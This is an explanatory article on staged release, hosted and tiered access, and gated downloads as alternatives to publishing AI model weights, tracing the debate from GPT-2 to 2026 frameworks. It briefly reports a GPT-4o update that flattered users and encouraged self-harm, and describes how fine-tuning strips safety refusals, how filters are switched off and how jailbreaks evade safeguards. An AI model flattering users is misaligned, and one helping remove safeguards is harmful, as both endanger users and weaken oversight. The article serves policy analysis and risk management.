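# Staged release and structured access as alternatives to open weights

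## What a developer gives up by publishing weights, and the options in between

Staged release and structured access let a developer share a capable artificial intelligence (AI) model without immediately putting a full copy on the internet for anyone to download. In a staged release, the developer publishes a family of models, or the capabilities of one model, in steps and observes how people use what was released at each step before taking the next. Under structured access, which Toby Shevlane set out in *Structured Access* (2022), people use the model without direct access to its weights, and the developer limits what they can do with it. Related arrangements include early previews for chosen partners, special terms for researchers and downloads for approved applicants. All these options fall between publishing the model outright and keeping it internal, and they differ mainly in what happens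 to the model's weights.

### Weights, and what a person can do with them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against examples until the network's output becomes useful. Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters (the weights plus some other learned numbers), and Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. At two bytes per parameter, Glimmer takes up about 60 gigabytes, which is large for a file but can be copied as perfectly as any other.

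Running a model, or inference, means using its weights to compute an output from an input. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

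Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Later fine-tuning costs far less. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used it to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite that experiment in arguing that regulators should decide who may use which class of AI system.

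A person who downloads a model can run it on a computer they choose. With hosted access, the model file stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. The user sends a request through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another) and receives only the answer. Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

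"Open-weight" models are those whose weights anyone may download. People often call them open source, but most of their developers withhold the training data and code. A "hosted" model may be run by a company other than its developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model to its own customers. A developer may therefore police its own service carefully while a competitor sells the same model with no policing.

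### The controls that stay with the host

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines, so the host can search the traffic for patterns of abuse, such as one account asking piece by piece for the parts of an attack, and can filter both requests and answers. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a provider sees only a small part of what its customers do with the answers. The developer receives no data from a downloaded copy. Filters can be released with the weights, but users can switch them off, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

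Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make. They slow the mass production of spam and hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on the first model's outputs. Someone with a local copy can make as many requests as their hardware allows. The largest models take a lot of computing and skill to serve and fine-tune, which limits who can run or modify them, so Tse and colleagues think the danger from frontier releases lies mostly with well-resourced actors. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the result, and people who could never have done that work can then run it.

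A developer that hosts its model can also close the accounts of customers who break its rules. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model served through an API, which barred targeted political advertising. OpenAI could enforce this by monitoring how customers used the model and cutting off anyone who broke the rule. If people run downloaded copies instead, the developer has no accounts to close. A licence may still forbid the same uses, but the developer has to discover the breach and pursue the person responsible. Tse and colleagues note that modified versions often reappear on download sites without the original restrictions.

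When someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, a developer that hosts its model can fix the service for every user at once, and users can't opt out. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw are the least likely to install it.

A host can also withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since been downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken down the page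 and issued a warning. Bengio and colleagues consider taking down a page a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it doesn't remove the copies that people already have.

Some protections remain after publication because they are built into the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, and can train refusals that are harder than usual to undo. Tse and colleagues rate data filtering among the most durable defences now available, but how much protection it gives is uncertain. Casper and colleagues know of no refusal or "unlearning" method that has withstood more than several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning under independent attack. Filtered models can withstand thousands of steps, but the attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker can get the data. A filtered model can also use dangerous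 information that someone pastes into the prompt. After release, the developer cannot improve any of these protections in copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, but it can host a model first and publish the weights later if the model proves harmless.

### Four questions about any release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges release options along a line with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, use this line to argue that open versus closed is a false dichotomy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks in red the point on a similar line where users start to receive weights, because every option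 past that point is irreversible.

A single scale from closed to open groups together options with very different risks, such as a hosted preview for forty companies and a hosted chatbot for the whole public. Four questions distinguish the options better: what the developer hands over, to whom, when, and whether the developer can take it back.

| Option | What people get | Who gets it | When | Can the developer take it back? |
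|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Weaker models or fewer capabilities first, stronger ones later | Often everyone; sometimes a group that widens at each step | In steps, with pauses to observe | It can cancel later steps; it cannot recall weights already out |
| Hosted access | Answers from the model | Anyone who accepts the terms | From launch | Yes |
| Limited preview | Answers from an early model | A small chosen group | Before wider release | Yes |
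| Tiered access | More capability or looser safeguards at higher tiers | The public at the bottom, verified users above | At launch or later, once a user passes the checks | Yes, user by user |
| Research access | Extra queries, a view of the internals, occasionally the weights | Vetted researchers and auditors | Before or after release | Yes, unless they hold a copy |
| Secure enclave | Use or testing of weights inside hardware whose operator cannot read them | Approved testers or customers | Before or after release | Largely, if the developer controls the keys and the hardware holds |
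| Gated download | The weights | Approved applicants | After approval | No; it can end the licence but not retrieve the copy |
| Delayed open release | Answers at first, the weights later | Customers at first, then anyone | Weights follow after a period of hosted or private use | Yes until publication, then no |

Other writers sometimes use these terms differently. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, uses "gated access" for both identified people downloading weights and vetted researchers using a special API. These two arrangements have similar answers to the second question but different answers to the fourth.

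A developer can also combine a limited preview, hosted access and a delayed open release. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write that document, so this is the developer's own account. Meta instead varies access by model. TechCentral.ie reports that it published the weights of Muse Spark Open in 2026 while keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

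### One model, three rows

Suppose a model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working programs to exploit them. A bank's security team would want to use it to repair the bank's systems, while a ransomware gang would want to use it to exploit the same flaws.

Suppose the developer starts with a limited preview, giving forty software makers hosted access for three months. These companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products while almost nobody else has access to it. Then someone using one partner's account starts probing a hospital network that the partner has no connection to. The developer notices the requests, closes the account and warns the hospital. The intruder keeps whatever they have already learned but can no longer use the model through that account. Meanwhile, a small software company outside the forty has had no help, though the model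 could find the flaws in its products just as easily.

After the preview, the developer opens the service to the public in two tiers. The ordinary version explains a flaw and how to repair it but declines to write the exploit. A professional tester who proves her identity and shows a client's permission gets reduced refusals, meaning the model answers requests that the ordinary version turns down. The gang can try to trick the ordinary version, steal the tester's login or set up a fake security firm. Any of these might work for a while, but each leaves records on the developer's servers, and the developer can block that method of access once it detects the misuse.

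Now a university laboratory asks for the weights to study what happens inside the network when the model recognises a flaw. The applicants are honest, and the developer checks them properly before approving a gated download. A visiting student copies the file to a home computer, and six weeks later it turns up on a file-sharing site. The developer can cancel the laboratory's licence and ask the site to delete the file. But it cannot delete the copy the gang has already downloaded, and cheap fine-tuning will remove the model's refusals.

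### The argument for the middle options

The case for choosing one of these options over plain publication, when a model has a skill like this one, rests on six premises.

1. Some capabilities would do serious harm if anyone could use them without limit. The claim covers a few abilities, with break-ins to computer systems and help with biological weapons as the usual candidates. Toh and Jain describe them as "dangerous in some hands and harmless in most".
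2. Keeping the weights keeps controls that publication gives up.
3. Those controls work well enough against determined misusers. A ban means little if the offender can be back within the hour under another name, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers of hosted models have overridden safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services.
4. No equally capable open-weight model is available meanwhile. If one is, the gang downloads that instead, and the marginal risk of publishing (the harm that it adds to what would happen without it) is small. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.
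5. Most benefits of openness survive. These include independent scrutiny, research on a model's internals, adaptation to neglected languages, use on private data or without an internet connection, and a wider spread of power over the technology.
6. Outsiders can hold whoever decides on access to account. A host that can refuse a criminal can also refuse a competitor or a critic. Shevlane treats the concentration of power in developers' hands as the obvious objection to his proposal, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

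The argument needs all six premises, and the conclusion changes depending on which one fails. If (1) or (4) is false, there is little harm to prevent, and the developer may as well publish. If (2) is false, restriction has drawbacks and serves no purpose. If (3) is false, the developer should keep the model from outsiders altogether, because hosted access would admit malicious users as well as legitimate ones. If (5) is false, the middle options are nearly as bad for society as withholding the model. If (6) is false, they may still reduce misuse, but they leave a private company with unchecked power over who may use an important technology.

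Whether the premises hold also depends on the model and the option. A gated download relies on (2) far less than a hosted service does, since each approved applicant receives a copy of the weights. Premise (4) can be true when a developer opens a limited preview and false by the time the preview ends, if another company has published an equally capable model in the meantime.

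## How thinking about release changed between 2019 and 2026

In 2019 the debate about releasing AI models was mostly about which findings, code and model files a laboratory should make public. The answers left gaps that raised new questions, and by 2026 the debate also covered what people may do with a hosted model, how a developer should check who they are, and whether a government should have to approve their access.

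### Deciding what to publish, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI prompted much of the early debate in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, which gave it time to study the risks between releases. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work. These were isolated experiments. AI had advanced too fast for the field to develop the kind of procedures that biologists and computer-security researchers already had for handling potentially harmful findings.

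The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to report what their paper contributed, what harm might follow and how much computing they had used, and to discuss consequences openly with colleagues. It asked research leaders to review risks while a project was still an idea, and to praise the people who raised them. It asked conferences to mark authors on how seriously they had thought about consequences, and to send papers that looked dangerous to a separate panel of people from several disciplines. The panel might suggest redacting a passage, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

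Early versions of several later ideas appear here. The Partnership wanted authors to focus on the capability their own paper added, which is close to what people now call marginal risk. It wanted them to report computing costs partly because those costs indicate what an attacker would need to train something similar. It also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used in the life sciences. It warned conferences not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors had listed, because authors would soon learn to list fewer.

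All of this concerned research up to publication. Partnership on AI acknowledged that AI companies often don't clearly separate publishing a result from launching a product, and it left rules for products to later work.

### Lending a tool instead of sharing information

From 2020, customers could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API without getting a copy of the model. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed this arrangement as a general approach. It started from the premise that withholding information is too blunt a way to prevent misuse. A model file is "how-to" information, like a blueprint, and someone who knows enough to use it well generally knows enough to misuse it.

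Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot model that sometimes produced offensive replies, but withheld the code that generates text from it. Users couldn't get any replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online got all of them, including the offensive ones. Shevlane concludes that developers can't share a model's information in a way that allows only good uses, and should instead control how people interact with the model.

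Once hosted access was an established option, people needed a way to compare it with the others. Solaiman's 2023 gradient places the options on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. It also separates the parts of a system that a developer might release into three groups: those that give access to the model itself, those that help outsiders judge its risks, such as test results and descriptions of the training data, and those that help outsiders build a copy, such as the training code. A developer can release one group and withhold another.

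Solaiman also plotted the generative models announced from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had become more closed after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies mostly kept their more powerful ones closed. Caution about risk and commercial interest could explain this pattern equally well. The gradient describes a trade-off in which more open systems are easier to audit and study but harder to control, while more closed ones concentrate power in the companies that can afford to build them. It doesn't specify which level a developer should choose.

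*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the same year, was more prescriptive. Seger and her co-authors thought that open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some near-future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They asked how else a developer might provide three claimed benefits of openness: outside testing, faster progress and wider control over the technology.

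For outside testing, Seger and her co-authors proposed "staged-release impact testing". The developer offers successively larger versions of a model through an API, watches how people use each one, and fixes problems before offering the next. The results also inform the later decision about whether to release the weights. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would be dangerous, because anyone who downloads them can remove those safeguards. A trial without problems is weaker evidence that release is safe, since users of a hosted model may not have been able to fine-tune it freely. Seger and her co-authors therefore wanted testers to have fine-tuning access before any open release. They conceded that competitors can take the market during the wait, and that people who would benefit from the model get it later.

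Some auditors need more access than an API normally allows. The paper suggested giving them either a gated download, which could leak, or a special research API that would let trusted outsiders fine-tune the model without holding a copy. Under either option the developer chooses its own auditors and may choose friendly ones, so the paper proposed that governments consider compulsory audits of large and potentially dangerous models. It also suggested that governments might have to authorise the release of such models.

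### How much evidence a restriction needs

The US government decided in 2024 not to restrict open weights. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict those then available (NTIA, 2024). NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and a ban would have made that evidence harder to collect.

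To guide later decisions, the agency proposed that officials write down, for each risk, the warning signs to watch, the level at which they would consider stepping in, and the measures they might take. The measures could include controls on things other than the model, such as the physical materials a weapon requires, as well as a licence that developers must obtain before release or a rule that certain models stay hosted.

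Officials would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions on weights work best within that window. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Five months is very little time to test a closed model, agree that it has crossed a threshold and bring a rule into force. NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively.

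The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, reported that the "open" and "closed" camps outside government had begun to agree that open models were a lasting and positive part of the field but also carried risks. Its paper listed seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen unresolved questions.

Solaiman and several co-authors then questioned whether release was the right thing to measure. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a model available from people being able to use it, which depends roughly on whether they have the means to run it (resourcing), whether they can operate it (usability) and whether it serves their purpose (utility). Few people own machines that can run the largest open models, but a fraudster who cannot code can use a hosted chatbot. So keeping the weights private does not by itself keep a capability from unskilled people, and a convenient hosted service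 may make it easier for them to use.

### Who the user is

Providers of hosted services also have trouble judging users' intent. A request to find a flaw in server software reads the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it, so a filter that checks only the request must allow it for both or block it for both.

In 2025 Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another US think tank, proposed in *Asymmetry by Design* that developers give users "differential access" to AI cyber tools. Developers would spread low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even then, defenders would have priority, so that they could prepare before attackers got something similar. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for verified users works on a related principle.

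Özcan and colleagues proposed extending identity checks to the weights themselves. Credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. This follows the example of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which vet applicants before giving them access to biomedical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives no access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

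Özcan and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are under control. This reverses the burden of proof in the NTIA report, where the agency wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted anything. When the evidence is thin, developers can release weights under the agency's rule but should withhold them under the later one. The agency could reply that researchers learn about open models largely by having them. Özcan and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible, so a developer that waits for proof of harm will get it too late. Their argument is strongest for a capability that no open model yet has.

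### Tying access to capability thresholds

Both rules depend on someone measuring how dangerous a model is, which the leading developers had started to do. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, each sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. A test result can therefore determine the terms on which outsiders use a model.

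In February 2026, OpenAI treated a new coding model as "High" on its scale of cyber capability as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", which none of its earlier models had reached. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI was releasing Astra more widely at the same time, so the threshold limited some of what most users could do with the model but did not prevent them from using it.

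The obvious weakness of these frameworks is that the company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what follows. Özcan and colleagues raised this when OpenAI promised to test a planned open-weight model against its framework and then delayed the release on safety grounds. They welcomed the precedent but noted that nobody outside the company oversaw it.

Thresholds also bind only the company that adopts them. According to one paper, by mid-2025 Anthropic had flagged its Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published the weights of a model with higher general benchmark scores. The paper concludes that one company was withholding what another gave away. The comparison doesn't prove this, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, and the paper acknowledges that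 the scores are not exactly comparable to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. But even if the two models had been equally dangerous, Anthropic's policy could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its weights.

### Giving the decision to public bodies

The US government intervened in access decisions in June 2026. Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, published that September, would make public control routine. Solaiman, Shevlane and Seger had mostly described choices for a developer to make about its own model, whereas Toh and Jain want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to sort systems into three tiers and decide who may use each.

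| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Identified users, with checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the work with the gravest consequences | Vetted organisations, with a record of every use | Not public |

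The regulator would score a system on its capability, how far it acts without supervision, how much harm an error could do in its field, and its declared use together with its safety record. The highest of the four scores would set the tier. A tutoring program that can also break into computer networks would be in Tier 3 because of its capability, even though its educational purpose points to Tier 1. A developer whose safeguards don't survive hostile fine-tuning would get the narrowest access within its tier, or a provisional place in the next tier up.

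Toh and Jain considered leaving the assignment to developers, which is fast but gives outsiders no independent check. They also considered writing thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. They prefer an independent evaluator that certifies each assignment against published tests. They would like a standards body to publish common criteria for use across borders, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

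The scheme is still preliminary, with no numerical cut-offs between tiers and only illustrative curves relating capability to access. Under the highest-score rule, a system offered for operational use in aviation goes into Tier 3 on its declared use alone, so a modest maintenance model for airlines could face the same restrictions as the most capable model available. General-purpose models could face too few restrictions, because users find applications that the developer never declared.

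Toh and Jain expect some developers in some countries to publish powerful weights whatever regulators decide, and claim only that tiers would make this rarer and more expensive. A national body can forbid a domestic company to publish a model, but it has no authority over a foreign company that releases an equivalent one, so premise (4) would depend on how many countries joined the scheme.

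## Staged release: publishing a model in steps

In a staged release of weights, a developer publishes the weakest model in a family first, pauses to see how people use it, and can withhold the stronger models if it causes serious harm. The pause is useful mainly if the developer could learn something that would change its plan. A phased rollout of a hosted product also widens access step by step, but the developer can reverse any step, which it can't do with published weights. In a delayed release, the developer waits for outside conditions to change, typically for rival models to catch up, and doesn't need to learn anything about its own model in the meantime.

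### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt in fluent English for a page or more. Even on familiar subjects, though, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

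A day later, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers were mostly hostile. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

In May, OpenAI updated its original post with a plan to release the model in stages. It published the 355-million-parameter version and shared the two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security. It also released a large collection of text generated by all four sizes, so that anyone could study the larger models' output without their weights. The 774-million version followed in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

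Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, during the pauses, OpenAI staff watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They also talked to security experts and officials. The credibility scores in the table come from a partner study at Cornell University.

| Version and date in 2019 | Mean credibility of its news stories, out of 10 | What OpenAI had seen by the next release | What that left open |
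|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, February | Not tested | Talk of misuse, mostly from people without the skills, which had faded by May; useful writing and coding tools | What people would do with a more fluent version |
| 355 million, May | 6.07 | Hobbyists' chat bots, but no direct misuse on public forums | Whether skilled groups were working in private |
| 774 million, August | 6.72 | Talk of spam and phishing, with no code behind it | Whether three months was long enough to build anything |
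| 1.5 billion, November | 6.91 | No further release to decide on | Whether misuse would come later, when OpenAI could only warn people |

### What the partners found

For the Cornell study, OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger versions, and Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain used software to remove stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 10. Each version had roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the second doubling raised the score by less than a third as much as the first, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that smaller increase from chance. OpenAI said in November that the small difference made it more inclined to publish the largest model.

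The averages may understate what a propagandist would gain, since they could generate many stories and post only the best. Nineteen readers gave the largest model's stories full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. In an earlier Cornell test, where a person picked the most readable few of every 20 stories, readers found the selected stories from the two larger models about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. All the stories in the later study began from the opening sentence of one news article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores don't show how the models would do on other subjects or in other kinds of writing.

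Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

A team that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The models reproduced the vocabulary and positions of their sources, though they occasionally generated text that contradicted those positions. The team then tested a detector built around GROVER, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector identified only a small share of the fine-tuned models' text, but it almost never misclassified human writing as machine-generated.

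OpenAI published the largest model despite this unwelcome finding. The decision is easier to defend because people could already fine-tune the smaller versions. Another group had fine-tuned the smallest one to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews. Withholding the largest model would have prevented only the extra harm it made possible beyond the smaller ones.

Two more partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, were still working on bias and on ways to detect text from fine-tuned models when the final report came out.

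Under OpenAI's agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after reporting something unflattering.

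Most of the evidence about the largest model came from partners and OpenAI staff who tested it directly. The public stages added a record of what people chose to do with the smaller versions on their own.

### Detecting the text

Software might recognise machine-written text even when readers can't. OpenAI's simplest detector classified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector, built on a language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% for the largest.

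An accuracy of 95% is still too low for a website to rely on. If machines wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 posts that people wrote. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and warned that fine-tuning made detection harder. It released the stronger detector to researchers, while admitting that it could also help people test whether their text would escape detection.

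### What a stage is worth

These pauses took nine months in all. Whether that time was well spent depends on the value of information, which is how much a decision improves if one learns something before making it.

Let *p* be the chance that the full model would do some serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *d* be the chance that a stage exposes the problem in time for the developer to cancel the rest of the release. On average, the stage prevents *p* × *d* × *H* of harm. It is worthwhile if that exceeds *C*, the value lost to the delay, including the research people couldn't do and the products they couldn't build while they waited.

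Suppose *p* is 5% and *H* is 100 units of harm. A stage that was certain to expose the problem would prevent 5 units of expected harm, enough to justify a delay with a downside of 3 units. If the developer notices only 40% of misuse in time, the same stage prevents only 2 units, which doesn't justify the delay. With these numbers, *d* has to be above 60% for the stage to be worthwhile.

A release stage without incident is also weaker evidence of safety than a developer might hope. If monitoring catches a problem 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm, such a stage should lower the estimated chance of harm only from 5% to about 3%.

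Releasing a model in steps is useful only if a finding at one step could stop the next. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's results or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan for the last version, but it didn't say how bad either would have to be. Solaiman and colleagues later admitted that they had struggled to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for better methods.

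The calculation leaves out the time a pause gives others to prepare. Researchers can build detectors and the public can learn to distrust what it reads, whether or not the developer discovers anything. OpenAI also hoped for this. Time to prepare can justify a pause even when *d* is close to zero, but the developer is then choosing a delayed release and would do just as well to publish nothing until the end.

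### Do small models predict large ones?

Releasing a smaller model first can reveal a problem with the next one only if the two behave alike. The trend in credibility across the smaller versions would have led OpenAI to expect a bigger increase with the largest version than it found. Its bias tests showed no significant difference between the two largest versions for gender, race or religion, but the two did differ on language. When given a sentence in Bangla, the largest model replied in Bangla or related languages more often than the 774-million-parameter version did, though much of what it wrote was gibberish.

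The detection work is less reassuring, because detectors trained on text from small versions of the model did worse on text from large ones, though detectors trained on large versions worked well on small ones. A website that had built its defences using only the small February model would have been poorly prepared for the large November one.

A parameter count can also overstate a model's ability. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's. In *Addendum*, a short post, he compared the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. His model scored 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and the gap was much wider on two other tests. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, but he decided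 not to publish it.

All this evidence comes from one model family in 2019, and the surprises were mild. It doesn't rule out a later family in which a dangerous skill appears only in the largest version, the case in which staging by size would fail worst.

### Would anyone see the misuse?

OpenAI had no usage data from downloaded copies, so it had to look for misuse from outside, and what it found was conversations about misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method can detect amateurs who boast on forums but not organised criminals or governments. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but had little information about the results.

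They also thought that anyone building a misuse tool would need time to fit it into an existing operation, and that easier interfaces would eventually let people with no programming skill use the model. Both points weaken the evidence from a three-month pause. For GPT-2, *d* was probably high for crude, early abuse and very low for patient abuse, which is likely to do more damage.

Solaiman noted in 2023 that staged releases have no standard timetable, and that serious research on a system's social effects can take from several weeks to years. A longer pause would raise *d*, but it would also raise *C* and give other developers more time to publish first.

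### Would anyone publish first?

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work, and hoped only to limit how many did. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Several developers followed OpenAI in holding back their larger models, but the approach depended on every developer able to publish such a model doing the same.

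*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 and put the weights online while OpenAI's were still private. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The replica came close to the original on most of the standard tests. The students argued that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed that replication was hard, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

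They adapted code from GROVER, whose developers had also held back their largest model, and prepared their data with a tool that OpenAI had released alongside the small versions of GPT-2. The early stages of two cautious releases therefore helped others avoid waiting for the final stage. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that OpenAI couldn't keep the larger model secret once it had described it and published a smaller one.

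By November, other groups had released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged. It kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. In the calculation, *H* had shrunk. Cancelling the last stage would have prevented very little, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could already get one.

Imitation has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, on beating GPT-2's score on a group of benchmarks with about three hours of training and $73 of computing, compared with $43,000 originally. Students can't afford to reproduce today's leading models, but well-funded, competing developers can. A stage stops being useful once one of them releases a comparable open-weight model, so the open-weight lag limits how long it can last.

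### Size is a blunt control

Shevlane objects to staged release as a whole and calls model size a "very imprecise" way to control use. A smaller model is worse at everything, including writing fake news, so legitimate users lose as much as malicious ones. OpenAI also could not stop people from modifying any version of GPT-2 once they had it. Shevlane therefore classes the release as selective disclosure, where the developer chooses which information to hand over, rather than structured access.

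He is right about control. Staging by size is easier to justify as a way to learn, because releasing a weak model publicly can let the developer see who is interested and what they try. But the developer cannot take back a model it has released, and it can learn much of the same from a hosted version that it can switch off.

### Testing the finished model before release

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice in the summer of 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reports that the first delay, in June, was to improve the product. The July delay was for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He had no new release date at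 that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched both sizes of the model on 5 August.

During the delay, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other models. The copies performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields.

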